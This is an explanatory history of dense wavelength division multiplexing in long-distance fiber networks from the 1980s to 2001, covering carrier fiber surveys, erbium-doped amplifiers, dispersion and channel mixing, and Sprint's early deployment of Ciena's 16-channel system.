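# Dense wavelength division multiplexing and the growth of fiber capacity

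## What limited the capacity of a long-distance fiber route before DWDM?

Dense wavelength division multiplexing (DWDM) sends many closely spaced wavelengths of light through one optical fiber, each carrying its own signal. Between 1995 and 2001, it helped raise the capacity of the best commercial equipment from 2.5 to 800 gigabits per second per fiber (a gigabit is a billion bits). Telephone and internet carriers were also laying large amounts of new cable in those years, and they ended up with far more capacity than their traffic needed. How much of the excess came from DWDM and how much from new cable is relevant to AI, because companies are building data centers quickly while better chips and algorithms raise what each one can do.

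Carriers installed the first DWDM systems on fiber they already had in the ground. Much of it dated from the 1980s, and almost every strand carried a single wavelength.

### A fiber link around 1990

A laser at one end of the fiber switched on for a 1 and off for a 0, and a photodetector at the other end turned the flashes back into an electrical signal. Each fiber normally carried light in only one direction, so a telephone conversation needed two fibers.

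A digital phone call takes 64,000 bits per second, a tiny part of what such a laser can send. Engineers therefore used time division multiplexing to put many calls on one laser, sending a few bits from each call in a fixed rotation. The standard American building block, the DS-3 signal, held 672 calls and ran at about 45 megabits per second. *Terrestrial Lightwave Systems*, Sanferrare's 1987 account of AT&T's equipment, described a system that combined nine DS-3s into one stream of 417 megabits per second, or 6,048 calls. The version due that year combined 36 DS-3s, for 24,192 calls on one pair of fibers.

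Glass fiber absorbs some of the light passing through it, and the pulses spread as they travel until neighboring ones overlap. AT&T's system needed a regenerator at least every 46 km to deal with both problems. In each regenerator, a detector converted the weak pulses into a current, a timing circuit recovered the timing of the bits, a decision circuit determined whether each interval held a 1 or a 0, and a laser sent out clean pulses. A regenerator worked at only one bit rate and in one direction. *Atlanta Fiber System Experiment* (1978), a Bell Laboratories paper, uses "repeater" to mean two regenerators, one for each direction.

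In *U.S. Long Distance Fiber Optic Networks*, a study for NASA, Blustain, Guenther and colleagues (1986) assumed a repeater site every 40 km for 1985 equipment. At that spacing, a 600 km route would have 14 sites between its ends and 28 regenerators for every pair of fibers in use.

The capacity of a route, in each direction, is a product:

capacity = lit fiber pairs × wavelengths per fiber × bit rate per channel

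A channel is one wavelength and the signal it carries, and a lit pair is a pair of fibers with equipment attached. Before DWDM, each lit pair nearly always carried one channel in each direction. A cable of 20 strands with 2.5-gigabit equipment on all ten pairs could therefore carry 25 gigabits per second each way, and carriers reserved part of that for failures.

### What the builders of the 1980s left

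The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, asked carriers each year how much fiber they owned. *Fiber Deployment Update* (Kraushaar, 1996) compiled their answers for the end of 1995. It uses two units, the route mile, which is a mile of path, and the fiber mile, which is a mile of one strand. In its example, two cables of ten fibers each along the same 100-mile path make 100 route miles and 2,000 fiber miles.

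A network's capacity depends on both its fiber miles and its terminal equipment, the lasers, receivers and multiplexers at the ends of the fiber. A cable can contain both lit fiber, which has this equipment and can carry traffic, and dark fiber, which lacks it. Equipped capacity is what the installed fiber and terminal equipment can carry now. Potential capacity is what the fiber could carry if every strand had the best equipment then on sale, so it rises whenever a manufacturer releases faster equipment, even if no carrier lays fiber or buys equipment.

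| Long-distance carrier, end of 1995 | Route miles | Fiber miles | Average fibers per route | Share lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 46,083 | 1,417,600 | 30.8 | 47.3% |
| MCI | 23,160 | 567,400 | 24.5 | not reported |
| Sprint | 22,996 | 467,200 | 20.3 | 77.2% |
| LDDS WorldCom | 11,127 | 266,200 | 23.9 | 69.0% |
| All carriers in the survey | 107,589 | 2,777,300 | 25.8 | not reported |

Most of this fiber was already in place at the end of 1988, when the same carriers owned 1.72 million fiber miles, or 62% of the 1995 total. Sprint added only 4% to its fiber over the next seven years. *Fiber Optics Communication* (1988), also from Bell Laboratories, forecast that by 1988 the long-distance carriers would have met their near-term goals for laying cable, which was about right, at least for Sprint.

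At the time, the planned capacity looked excessive. Layton, in *Will Satellites and Optical Fiber Collide or Coexist?*, warned that the proposed fiber and satellite projects would raise long-distance capacity nearly eightfold in five years if all of them went ahead. Blustain and colleagues expected at least a five- or sixfold increase by the end of the decade and reported fears of a glut.

However, burying more strands than anyone needed made sense for a company that expected to grow, because doubling the strands raised the cost by only about half. In the prices that Blustain and colleagues used, a mile of 24-fiber cable cost $14,280, splicing it cost $966, and putting it in the ground cost $15,840, for a total of about $31,000. With 48 fibers, the cable and splicing cost twice as much but the installation cost the same, so the total was about $46,000. The company could also put off buying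 the electronics until the traffic arrived.

Kraushaar also estimated the potential capacity of all this fiber. He assumed 1.2 gigabits per second on every fiber pair, which is 28 DS-3s or 18,816 calls, and multiplied half the fiber miles by 28 to get about 36 million DS-3 miles (a DS-3 mile is one DS-3 over one mile). The 1995 mileage actually gives 39 million; 36 million fits the mileage of a year earlier, so he had probably carried the figure over. Equipment running at 1.2 gigabits was also old by then. With 2.5 gigabits on each pair, or 48 DS-3s, the same fiber had a potential capacity of roughly 67 million DS-3 miles, with no new cable.

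The lit shares are the least reliable numbers in the survey. Sprint reported that 55.8% of its fiber was lit at the end of 1994 and 77.2% a year later, which would mean it switched on about a fifth of a national network in twelve months. Kraushaar warned that abrupt changes in lit fiber from one year to the next could indicate problems with the data. Some carriers estimated their lit mileage with a fixed factor, and he noted that Sprint no longer seemed to, so a change of method may account for part of the jump. The jump is also suspect because Sprint's reported use rose only slightly, from 1.74 million DS-3 miles in 1992 to 1.84 million in 1995.

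Part of the rise may still be real. Sprint was installing equipment that made it easier to restore service after a failure, and redundant paths count as lit even when idle. The next edition of Kraushaar's *Fiber Deployment Update* reported 80.0% for Sprint at the end of 1996, so the higher level was at least not a one-year error.

That edition also revised AT&T's 1995 figures, because AT&T had been counting test fiber and other mileage that did not belong in the survey. Its route miles fell from 46,083 to 37,419, its fiber miles fell from 1,417,600 to 1,179,100, and its lit share rose from 47.3% to 54.7%. With smaller changes at other carriers, the 1995 totals became 97,112 route miles and 2,587,000 fiber miles. The average number of fibers on a route, which matters more than the national mileage for estimating how soon a route would fill up, barely changed, from 25.8 to 26.6.

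Carriers differed in how much spare fiber they had. If Sprint's figure of 77.2% lit is right, its average route of 20 strands had fewer than five dark ones left, enough for two more pairs. AT&T's average route had about 14 dark strands, on its revised figures. MIT Technology Review's *Wavelength Division Multiplexing* (1999) described a general shortage, in which the phone companies had laid cables of 24 to 36 fibers, people had talked of a glut, and carriers had since lit most of the dark strands. That description fits Sprint and WorldCom better than AT&T, which still had 47% of its fiber dark at the end of 1996.

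Lit fiber could also have spare capacity. If each pair carried 1.2 gigabits per second, as Kraushaar assumed, Sprint's lit strands could carry about 5 million DS-3 miles, nearly three times what it reported in use. On the same assumption, AT&T was using about 65% of its lit capacity. These ratios are rough because the carriers ran various bit rates, reserved some capacity for failures and in some cases estimated their DS-3 mileage.

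National averages are also a poor guide to the busiest routes, where a planner might have no strands left while a cable in the next state was half unused. Leasing by the big carriers offers some evidence of this. *Bandwidth needs spur fiber diversity* (Palumbo, 1996) quoted the chief operating officer of IXC Communications, a Texas company that leased capacity to other carriers, attributing its expansion to growing demand from AT&T, MCI, Sprint and GTE. But he had capacity to sell, and some of his customers wanted a second path more than they wanted extra capacity. The shortage of the mid-1990s was probably real but limited to some routes.

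### Enlarging a full route

A route's capacity was the product of the number of fiber strands, the number of wavelengths on each strand and the bit rate of each wavelength. A planner whose route was full could increase any of the three.

Once all the dark (unused) strands in a cable were in use, adding more required a new cable. Kraushaar's rule of thumb for buried fiber was $65,000 per route mile, excluding electronics, or about $24 million for a 600 km route. Laying cable was also slow, and MIT Technology Review pointed out that digging beside a working cable risks cutting it.

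Carriers had mostly increased capacity by raising the bit rate. AT&T's first commercial system, in 1980, ran at 45 megabits per second, and the one due in 1987 ran at nearly 1.7 gigabits, 37 times as fast. A carrier paid to buy and bury the cable only once. For each upgrade, it replaced the regenerators but kept their huts and, in AT&T's design, most of the multiplexing equipment at the ends. Sanferrare stressed that the 1.7-gigabit system could span the same distance between sites as the 417-megabit one, since a shorter span would have required new sites between the old ones. In 1994 Sprint announced that new terminal equipment could more than double its network's capacity without new cable.

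Raising the bit rate made the signal harder to receive. Each doubling halves the time, and so the light, available for each pulse, and the receiver needs twice the power to read the stream as reliably. The pulses are also closer together, so it takes less spreading to blur them. According to Alferness, in *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*, commercial systems at 10 gigabits per second did not arrive until the late 1990s, after engineers had developed lasers with a purer color, separate modulators to do the switching, and more sensitive detectors. In 1995, a planner who already had 2.5 gigabits per second on every fiber pair could not yet buy a faster system.

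The remaining option was to send more wavelengths through each fiber, which AT&T had already done on its Northeast Corridor route between Boston and Washington. The New York to Washington section opened in February 1983 at 90 megabits per second, using light of 0.82 micrometers and regenerators about 7 km apart. AT&T planned to add two more 90-megabit wavelengths, each with its own set of regenerators at every site. By 1984 it had a laser at 1.3 micrometers, where glass absorbs less light. A wavelength from this laser carried 180 megabits and needed regenerators at only every other site. AT&T therefore added one wavelength instead of two, and reached the same total of 270 megabits with a quarter of the extra regenerators.

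The photodetector in a regenerator responds to light of every wavelength that reaches it, so it turns two signals on different wavelengths into one scrambled current. At each site, a carrier therefore had to separate the wavelengths with filters, pass each through its own regenerator and combine them again. On the 600 km route, four wavelengths on one pair of fibers needed 112 regenerators, the same number as four pairs with one wavelength each. The extra wavelengths saved only fiber, and a carrier with unused fibers in its cable had already paid for them. It could light another pair for the same money and do without the filters.

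The choice between adding wavelengths and sending a faster signal was closer. Blustain and colleagues assumed that 1.7-gigabit equipment would carry four times as much as 405-megabit equipment for 3.5 times the cost, saving an eighth per call. Using four separate wavelengths would save nothing and would also require filters. The faster signal's modest advantage would have been smaller still if a carrier adding wavelengths kept its old equipment running. But carriers had little reason to add them, because in 1986 bit rates were roughly doubling every year while long-distance traffic grew by about 11%. Blustain and colleagues called wavelength division multiplexing "cost-ineffective" and found that no carrier had used it since the Northeast Corridor. Sanferrare, of AT&T, saw a second wavelength mainly as a way to double a fiber's capacity until the next bit rate was ready.

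By the mid-1990s, some busy routes had no unused fibers left, and equipment for the next higher bit rate was late. These two conditions made more wavelengths desirable, but each wavelength still needed 28 regenerators on a 600 km route. This obstacle remained until the introduction of the optical amplifier, which strengthens every wavelength in a fiber at once.

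## How does DWDM send many signals through one fiber?

A DWDM system combines its wavelengths in one fiber, amplifies them together along the route and separates them at the far end. AT&T had already combined and separated wavelengths on its Northeast Corridor route in the early 1980s. The optical amplifier was the new part, and it determined which wavelengths a carrier could use.

### From the laser to the receiver

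Each channel starts with a laser that must stay at one precise wavelength near 1,550 nanometers (nm, billionths of a meter), where glass fiber absorbs the least light. The usual type, the distributed feedback laser, has a fine grating along its length that reflects only one wavelength back into the laser, so the laser emits that wavelength. The wavelength shifts by about 0.1 nm for each degree Celsius of temperature change, and the next channel may be only 0.8 nm away, so the transmitter also needs temperature control.

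Switching a laser on or off also shifts its wavelength slightly, which makes the pulses spread faster in the fiber. Alferness explains that for rates above several gigabits per second, engineers left the laser on and put a separate modulator in front of it. The modulator splits the light between two paths, then recombines it. For a 0, a voltage delays the light on one path by half a wavelength, so the two halves cancel. For a 1, the halves arrive in step and add up.

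A carrier's existing terminal equipment did not produce light at the precise wavelengths DWDM needed. A transponder received the ordinary optical signal, converted it to an electrical one, and used that to drive a laser and modulator at the right wavelength. Carriers could therefore keep much of their equipment. Kraushaar noted in his survey for 1996 that in some cases they could overlay the new technology on existing systems without replacing all the terminal equipment.

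The multiplexer then combines the wavelengths in one fiber, and a demultiplexer at the far end separates them. For large numbers of channels, both can be the same kind of glass chip, used in opposite directions. In the demultiplexer, the incoming light spreads into a row of parallel paths, each slightly longer than the one beside it. Light from all the paths overlaps where they end, and the differences in length mean that each wavelength reinforces itself at a different spot. An output fiber at each spot carries one channel to a separate photodetector. Alferness shows an early chip that separated 80 wavelengths.

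The system described so far carries signals in only one direction. The return signals usually took a second fiber, but Gandluru's *Optical Networking And Dense Wavelength Division Multiplexing (DWDM)* also describes systems that divided the wavelengths into two groups and sent one group each way through a single fiber. This saves a fiber but leaves fewer channels for each direction.

### The erbium-doped fiber amplifier

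Engineers measure the loss of light in decibels. A loss of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the power, and a loss of 20 leaves a hundredth. Good fiber loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer at 1,550 nm, so after 80 km only a fortieth of the light remains.

The standard remedy for weakened signals is a fiber, typically some meters long, with a little of the metal erbium in its glass core. A pump laser feeds steady light into this fiber along with the signals. The erbium ions absorb the pump light, which has a wavelength of 980 or 1,480 nm, and enter an excited state that holds the extra energy for several milliseconds. If a photon (a particle of light) from one of the signals passes an excited ion, it can trigger the ion to release its energy as a second photon with the same wavelength, phase and direction. Lasers also rely on this process, called stimulated emission. The two photons then trigger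 more ions, and the signal grows stronger.

Erbium ions in glass can amplify light over a range of wavelengths around 1,550 nm, so one amplifier strengthens every channel in that range. Alferness gives a typical gain of 20 to 30 decibels, or 100 to 1,000 times in power, which makes up for the loss over 50 to 100 km of fiber.

The channels hardly disturb one another, even though they all draw energy from the same ions, because the ions respond slowly. Digonnet, in *Erbium-Doped Fiber Amplifier*, puts the lifetime of the excited state at about 5 to 10 milliseconds. At 2.5 gigabits per second, a bit lasts 0.4 nanoseconds, so more than ten million bits pass in one lifetime. The gain therefore depends on the average power of the signals over that time and does not follow individual pulses. In a semiconductor amplifier, the main electronic alternative, the gain recovers within about a nanosecond,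 so pulses on one channel can alter the strength of the others.

Charles Koester and Elias Snitzer built a fiber amplifier in 1964, using neodymium excited by a flashlamp. According to Digonnet, David Payne's group at the University of Southampton reported the first erbium-doped one in 1987. The group's paper, *Low-noise erbium-doped fibre amplifier operating at 1.54μm*, describes a gain of up to 28 decibels, or more than 600-fold, in 3 meters of fiber. Bell Laboratories published a similar result later that year.

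Emmanuel Desurvire, who led much of the Bell Laboratories work, recalls in Photoniques (2025) that when he joined in 1986, his laboratory was interested in local networks, where the difficulty was dividing one signal among many users. In *bell labs had role in edfa development*, he objected that a history of Bell Laboratories had left out its part in the amplifier, and he pointed to a National Academy of Sciences account that credited both institutions with making it practical. Desurvire had a stake in the credit, but the Eduard Rhein Stiftung's *Invention of the erbium-doped fibre amplifier (EDFA)* also describes his work as independent of Payne's and about as early.

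Neither group's amplifier was ready for use in the field, because both needed laboratory lasers as pumps. In 1989 the Japanese telephone company NTT pumped an erbium amplifier with a small semiconductor laser at 1,480 nm and obtained a gain of 12.5 decibels from 16 milliwatts of absorbed light. The European Patent Office's *Emmanuel Desurvire* names Masataka Nakazawa, then at NTT, among the main contributors. Other NTT researchers showed in 1990 that pumping at 980 nm gave less noise and more gain for the same power, which encouraged manufacturers to develop reliable lasers at that wavelength. The first commercial erbium amplifier appeared in 1992, five years after the Southampton paper.

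### How many channels fit

The capacity of one fiber in one direction is:

capacity = number of channels × bit rate per channel

number of channels = usable bandwidth ÷ channel spacing

The usable bandwidth is the range of frequencies that the amplifiers can strengthen. Engineers usually measure it in hertz because equal steps in frequency are not exactly equal steps in wavelength. The frequency of light is its speed divided by its wavelength, so 1,530 nm light has a frequency of 195.94 terahertz (trillion hertz) and 1,565 nm light has a frequency of 191.56 terahertz. Erbium amplifiers normally cover the band between these frequencies, which is about 4.4 terahertz wide.

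Dividing this by the spacing and rounding down gives the following capacities:

| Channel spacing | Channels in 4.4 terahertz | Capacity at 2.5 gigabits per second each | Capacity at 10 gigabits per second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 gigahertz (about 1.6 nm) | 21 | 52.5 gigabits per second | 210 gigabits per second |
| 100 gigahertz (about 0.8 nm) | 43 | 107.5 gigabits per second | 430 gigabits per second |
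| 50 gigahertz (about 0.4 nm) | 87 | 217.5 gigabits per second | 870 gigabits per second |

Manufacturers need to agree on wavelengths for their lasers and filters to work together, so the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes a grid of channel frequencies. The current version (ITU, 2020) sets channels relative to 193.1 terahertz and allows spacings of 12.5 to 100 gigahertz and wider.

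The band took years to reach this width. Payne's 1987 amplifier had a bandwidth of a little over 300 gigahertz, enough for about three channels at 100-gigahertz spacing. *Dispersion-shifted optical fibers adapt to network capacity and data rate changes* (Wildeman and Weinstein, 1995) gave the signal band of erbium amplifiers as 1,530 to 1,560 nm, which is 3.8 terahertz, or 37 channels at the same spacing.

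The gain also had to be nearly equal across the band. If each amplifier boosts one channel by 1 decibel less than its neighbors, that channel has a fifth of their power after seven amplifiers. Engineers flattened the gain with filters and by combining different erbium-doped fibers. Digonnet describes a later experiment in which 365 signals went 13 times around a loop with ten amplifiers, traveling 6,850 km in total. At the end, the channels differed in power by about 7 decibels, or roughly 0.05 decibels for each pass through an amplifier.

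The channel spacing could shrink a long way before the signals overlapped. A signal that switches light on and off at 2.5 gigabits per second occupies about 5 gigahertz, so it leaves nearly all of a 200-gigahertz slot empty. In the mid-1990s, the stability of the lasers, the sharpness of the filters and the mixing of channels in the glass limited the spacing more than the width of the signals did. At higher bit rates the signals fill more of each slot, and a carrier eventually has to choose between faster channels and more of them.

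### The cost of another channel

Suppose a carrier wants to send 16 signals in one direction over 640 km, with an equipment site every 80 km. There are seven sites between the ends. Without optical amplifiers, each signal needs its own regenerator at each site:

16 signals × 7 sites = 112 regenerators

If the carrier combines the 16 signals in one fiber, it needs seven amplifiers instead of 112 regenerators. Two-way service doubles both numbers, to 14 amplifiers or 224 regenerators.

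Equal spacing of the sites is a simplification. With regenerators every 40 km, as on 1985 routes, the same job would take 15 sites and 240 regenerators. By 1995, according to Wildeman and Weinstein, carriers wanted spans of 120 to 140 km for their 2.4-gigabit systems. At 128 km, the route would need four intermediate sites and 64 regenerators. Amplified 10-gigabit systems, however, might need an amplifier about every 70 km. The ratio of regenerators to amplifiers therefore depends on the generation of equipment, but for 16 signals it is large in each case.

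An amplifier might save nothing over a regenerator when the fiber carries a single signal. But one amplifier replaces a regenerator for every signal, so it replaces two at two signals and 16 at 16. With equal spacing, the intermediate sites cost less on the amplified route once one amplifier costs less than the regenerators it replaces. A 17th signal would need seven more regenerators on the old system, one at each site, but no more amplifiers on the new one, provided the amplifiers have enough power to spare.

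This reversed the comparison that had kept carriers from adding wavelengths in the 1980s. Sending the signals through the same fiber now saved equipment at every site, so adding wavelengths could be worthwhile even for a carrier that still had unused fibers in its cable.

Each added channel still needs a laser, a modulator and a receiver, usually with a transponder at each end, and return traffic needs another set. The carrier also needs switches or multiplexers to fill the channel with data. Alexander and Berthold (1997) argued in *DWDM heralds the emerging multiwave optical layer* that this was an advantage, because the cost of a modular system depends mainly on the wavelengths in service. A carrier unsure of its future traffic could therefore buy channels as it needed them and put off laying cable. Both worked for Ciena, which sold DWDM equipment, but the cost structure they described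 follows from the design.

The carrier pays some of the cost at the start, because it has to install all seven amplifiers before the first channel can work. Each amplifier must be powerful enough for the number of channels the carrier eventually expects, since the channels share its output. If each channel needs 1 milliwatt, 16 channels need 16 milliwatts and 80 channels need 80.

DWDM raised potential capacity much faster than equipped capacity. When a manufacturer began selling a 16-channel system, the potential capacity of every suitable fiber immediately rose sixteenfold. Equipped capacity rose only on routes where a carrier installed amplifiers, and then by one channel for each set of terminal equipment the carrier added.

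Optical amplifiers also made it cheaper to raise the bit rate, because carriers no longer had to install new regenerators at every site. An optical amplifier strengthens light at any bit rate, so on a properly designed route a carrier could speed up a channel by changing only the transmitter and receiver, although faster signals might need more pump power.

### Noise, dispersion and mixing

An amplifier strengthens noise and distortion from earlier spans along with the signal, while a regenerator sends out clean new pulses. Carriers therefore still needed a regenerator for each channel on very long routes, and the distance between regenerators became one of the main measures of a DWDM system.

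The noise comes from the amplifier itself. Some excited erbium ions emit photons without a signal photon to trigger them, and a few of these photons travel along the fiber in the same direction as the signals. The rest of the amplifier strengthens this stray light too, and each later amplifier adds more noise.

Placing amplifiers closer together reduces the noise, since each one needs less gain and its noise is roughly proportional to its gain. Over 1,000 km, amplifiers spaced every 100 km must each multiply the light's power by 100, while amplifiers spaced every 50 km must each multiply it by only 10. The chain with closer spacing adds less than a fifth as much noise, but the carrier has to pay for twice as many amplifiers.

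The alternative is to send more power in each channel. In *Four-Photon Mixing and High-speed WDM Systems* (1995), Tkach, Chraplyvy and colleagues estimated that a 10-gigabit channel needed 1 milliwatt to cross 1,000 km with amplifiers every 100 km, plus a safety margin of several decibels.

Chromatic dispersion is the second limit. Different wavelengths travel through glass at slightly different speeds, and even a single channel contains a narrow range of wavelengths, so its pulses spread. Engineers measure dispersion in picoseconds per nanometer per kilometer (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second). At a dispersion of 16, two wavelengths 1 nm apart separate by 16 picoseconds every kilometer, while a bit at 10 gigabits per second lasts 100 picoseconds.

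According to Tkach and colleagues, a 10-gigabit signal can tolerate a total dispersion of about 1,000 picoseconds per nanometer. In fiber with a dispersion of 16 picoseconds per nanometer per kilometer, the signal reaches that limit after about 60 km. A 2.5-gigabit signal can go about 16 times as far, or about 1,000 km. Its pulses are four times as long, so they can spread four times as much before they overlap. They also spread a quarter as fast because they contain a quarter of the range of wavelengths.

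Carriers can undo most of this spreading by adding a fiber with strong dispersion of the opposite sign, which lets the slower wavelengths catch up. Tkach and colleagues simulated a compensating fiber with a dispersion of minus 800 ps/(nm·km), so 1.6 km of it would cancel the dispersion of 80 km of ordinary fiber. Low-loss compensating fiber was not readily available in 1995, but they expected the method to become attractive once it was.

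The third limit comes from the power of the light. Strong light slightly changes the refractive index of the glass, and so the speed of all the light passing through. A few milliwatts are enough to cause trouble, because the core of the fiber is less than a hundredth of a millimeter across and the effect builds up over many kilometers. A channel can distort its own pulses or those of its neighbors in this way. Channels can also mix to create light at new frequencies, an effect known as four-wave or four-photon mixing:

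new frequency = f₁ + f₂ − f₃

For channels at 193.1, 193.2 and 193.3 terahertz, adding the outer two and subtracting the middle one gives 193.2, so the new light falls on the middle channel, where no filter can remove it. N channels generate (N³ − N²)/2 of these mixing products, which is 9 for three channels, 224 for eight and 1,920 for sixteen.

Tkach and colleagues measured the effect by sending three 3-milliwatt signals through 25 km of fiber with almost no dispersion. Nine new frequencies appeared, and the strongest had only 1% of a channel's power. But when this strongest one fell on the middle channel, the power received there rose and fell by about 1 decibel, or roughly 20%. The change was this large because light waves add by amplitude, and power is the square of amplitude. A wave with 1% of the channel's power has 10% of its amplitude, so the combined amplitude varies between 0.9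 and 1.1 times the channel's own, and the power between 0.81 and 1.21 times.

The strength of the new light relative to the channels grows with the square of the power in each channel. Doubling that power to overcome noise therefore makes the mixing four times as severe, so long routes could not simply use stronger lasers.

Dispersion, however, suppresses mixing. It makes the channels travel at different speeds, so the new light generated in different stretches of fiber largely cancels instead of adding together. In a simulation of eight 10-gigabit channels over 360 km, Tkach and colleagues found that the signals were unreadable at zero dispersion and best at a dispersion of about 1, beyond which the spreading of the pulses made them worse. When the simulation included compensating fiber before each amplifier, the signals kept improving up to a dispersion of about 2 and then leveled off.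 A carrier could thus use fiber with enough dispersion to stop the channels from mixing, then cancel the accumulated spreading at the amplifier sites.

### The fiber already in the ground

A carrier could replace its lasers but could not change the dispersion of its buried fiber. Three types of fiber were in use by the mid-1990s. The table shows how far a 10-gigabit signal can travel through each without compensation before dispersion reaches the limit of 1,000 picoseconds per nanometer.

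| Fiber type | In production or use from | Dispersion near 1,550 nm | Distance at 10 gigabits per second | Mixing between channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard single-mode | 1983 | about 16 | about 60 km | weak |
| Dispersion-shifted | 1985 | about 0 | dispersion is not the main limit | severe |
| Non-zero-dispersion-shifted | 1993 | about 2, positive or negative | about 500 km | weak |

Manufacturers designed standard fiber for light of 1,310 nm, where its dispersion is close to zero. Lightwave's *Evolving fiber designs spur metro and long-haul applications* explains that the glass absorbs nearly 40% less light at 1,550 nm, so dispersion-shifted fiber moved the zero-dispersion point there to combine low loss with low dispersion. This fiber was excellent for one very fast channel, but having zero dispersion at 1,550 nm became a serious problem when carriers began to send several amplified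 channels near that wavelength.

Andrew Chraplyvy and Robert Tkach of Bell Laboratories suspected that a very small amount of dispersion would be enough to stop the mixing, so they looked through spools of dispersion-shifted fiber that their company had rejected for missing the specification. According to Nokia's *Turning garbage into gold*, several had a dispersion of plus or minus 2 instead of zero. In tests, these spools carried high-speed signals without measurable mixing, and AT&T's factory in Atlanta could make more of the fiber by slightly changing its specifications. Production under the name TrueWave began in 1993, according to Lightwave's *Nonzero-dispersion-shifted fiber*.

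In the FCC's survey for 1996, Kraushaar confused dispersion-shifted fiber with the later non-zero type. He wrote that carriers had replaced or supplemented older fiber with "dispersion shifted fiber", "specifically designed to support multiple wavelength operation". That description is wrong for the original dispersion-shifted fiber, which was on sale two years before the first erbium amplifier. Wildeman and Weinstein, who worked for the fiber manufacturer Corning, identified the original fiber's zero-dispersion point at 1,550 nm as the main source of the mixing problem and presented the non-zero type as the design for DWDM.

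Kraushaar probably meant the newer fiber. The industry used similar names for both kinds, and Weinstein's *Long-distance network trends involve latest fiber-optic technologies* describes carriers installing "new types of dispersion-shifted fibers" since the early 1990s. Lightwave's *Carriers carrier to expand fiber network* reported that IXC Communications planned to run ten 10-gigabit channels on a fiber pair and said that doing so economically required non-zero-dispersion fiber.

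Even the new fiber was not the best choice for every DWDM system. Wildeman and Weinstein described it as a compromise for four to eight channels that let 10-gigabit signals travel more than 300 km without regeneration. More dispersion would have allowed more closely spaced channels but shortened that distance.

Existing dispersion-shifted cable could also carry several wavelengths. Tkach and colleagues sent eight 10-gigabit channels through 137 km of it, spacing them unequally so that the new frequencies fell between the channels. This let them use four to five times as much power as equal spacings did. But unequal spacings fit poorly with a standard grid and become harder to find as channels are added. Owners of such cable remained at a disadvantage for years. Telecom Italia was only then introducing equipment that quadrupled the number of wavelengths on its dispersion-shifted fiber between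 Florence and Rome in 2002, according to Lightwave's *Marconi, Telecom Italia implement DWDM over dispersion-shifted fiber* (2002).

Tkach and colleagues noted that most of the fiber in the ground was not dispersion-shifted, which affected its owners' choice between a faster signal and more wavelengths. One 10-gigabit channel has the same capacity as four 2.5-gigabit channels. But on this standard fiber, with sites 80 km apart, the 10-gigabit signal would blur before it reached the first site unless the carrier added compensation, while the 2.5-gigabit signals could cross the whole 640 km. The dispersion that blurred the faster signal also kept the four slower ones from mixing. Carriers could therefore install the first DWDM systems on cable from the 1980s, using the 2.5-gigabit equipment they already knew.

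## How fast did the capacity of a fiber grow from 1995 to 2001?

Ryan (1997) reports in *wdm technology enriches sales, networks, and investments* that AT&T bought four-channel systems in late 1995 from its own equipment business, which soon became the separate company Lucent. With four channels at 2.5 gigabits per second, one fiber could carry 10 gigabits per second. By January 2001, carriers were installing equipment for 80 channels at 10 gigabits per second each, or 800 gigabits per second in total, 320 times the capacity of a single 2.5-gigabit channel.

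Manufacturers often announced a system long before any carrier used it, and more time passed before the system became common. The table therefore lists these three stages separately. Totals are for one fiber in one direction.

| System | Channels × gigabits per second | Total | Announced | First installation | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent | 4 × 2.5 | 10 | by late 1995 | AT&T, bought late 1995 | MCI also installing 4 channels in 1996 |
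| Several makers | 8 × 2.5 | 20 | by mid-1996 | Sprint, by June 1996 | current equipment in mid-1996 |
| Ciena | 16 × 2.5 | 40 | March 1996 | Sprint, by June 1996; live traffic in October | common by August 1998 |
| Pirelli | 32 × 2.5 | 80 | June 1996 | due early 1997 | spreading in August 1998 |
| Ciena | 40 × 2.5 | 100 | June 1996 | not known | after August 1998 |
| Lucent | 40 × 10 | 400 | February 1998 | Winstar, live by about March 2000 | 2000 or later |
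| Lucent and Nortel | 80 × 10 | 800 | Nortel, May 1999; Lucent, 2000 | NTT and WorldCom, January 2001 | 2001 or later |

### Sprint and Ciena

The best-documented of these steps is Sprint's purchase of 16-channel equipment. David Huber, an engineer, founded Ciena in 1992 to help cable companies fit more television channels into their lines. Pat Nettles, who joined in early 1994 and became chief executive, convinced him that long-distance telephone companies would be better customers. Ciena's history of its founding describes talks with Sprint from early 1995. Sprint's staff saw a prototype that looked finished from the front but was held together with tape at the back.

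Sprint signed a three-year supply agreement with Ciena in December 1995, after satisfactory laboratory tests that October. Sprint did not commit to a minimum purchase and owed nothing until the equipment had passed factory and field tests. Ciena launched the system on March 28, 1996. According to the launch release, it was the first commercially available 16-channel system and could carry 40 gigabits per second over 600 km on one pair of fibers.

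Sprint then announced that it had installed the system. The online copy of this release, Ciena's *40-Channel DWDM System Delivering 100 Gb/s of Capacity*, is undated, and its title refers to a different product, since the text describes a 16-channel system. The company's history dates the announcement to June 12, 1996, and Kotelly (1996), in *SuperComm 96 sparks lively interest in dense WDM*, also places it in June.

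Sprint first installed Ciena's system on a 200-mile route in the Midwest and was adding it to other key routes. Sprint already had 4- and 8-channel equipment in service. Marty Kaplan, its chief technology officer, said he had chosen Ciena's system because it could raise the capacity of various routes "by 16 times without the need for additional fiber". The system also let Sprint keep its existing equipment and add capacity in steps as it introduced new services.

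Sprint called this an increase of 1,600 percent. Sixteen times the old capacity is an increase of 1,500 percent, but the choice of baseline matters more than this error. The factor of 16 applies to a fiber that had carried one 2.5-gigabit channel. The new system would multiply capacity by four on a fiber that already carried four such channels, and by two on a fiber that carried eight. Sprint also applied the percentage to its whole national network, although the 200-mile route was less than 1% of its route mileage.

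The new system was not yet carrying customers' traffic when Sprint made the announcement. Ciena had shipped the equipment for field testing in May, Sprint accepted it in July, and live traffic began in October.

Sprint needed fiber partly because of traffic and partly because it was building four-fiber rings, in which two fibers carry traffic and two are spares in case of a cut. Its average route had so few unused fibers left that one more ring could take nearly all of them. This helps explain how Sprint could be short of fiber although the traffic it reported to the FCC had barely grown since 1992. Ciena's launch release also attributed the need for bandwidth to both such rings and new services.

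In the new equipment's first months on the market, through the end of October 1996, Ciena recorded $54.8 million in revenue, all of it from Sprint. A typical system cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million, so this was enough for roughly 35 to 110 systems. The following year, Ciena's revenue was $373.8 million, nearly all from the 16-channel system, and Sprint and WorldCom accounted for 97% of it. In February 1998, *Wave-division multiplexing in the Sprint long distance network* (Butler and Polson, 1998) described a dramatic increase in the usable bandwidth of cable that Sprint had installed in the 1980s.

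### From 16 channels to 80

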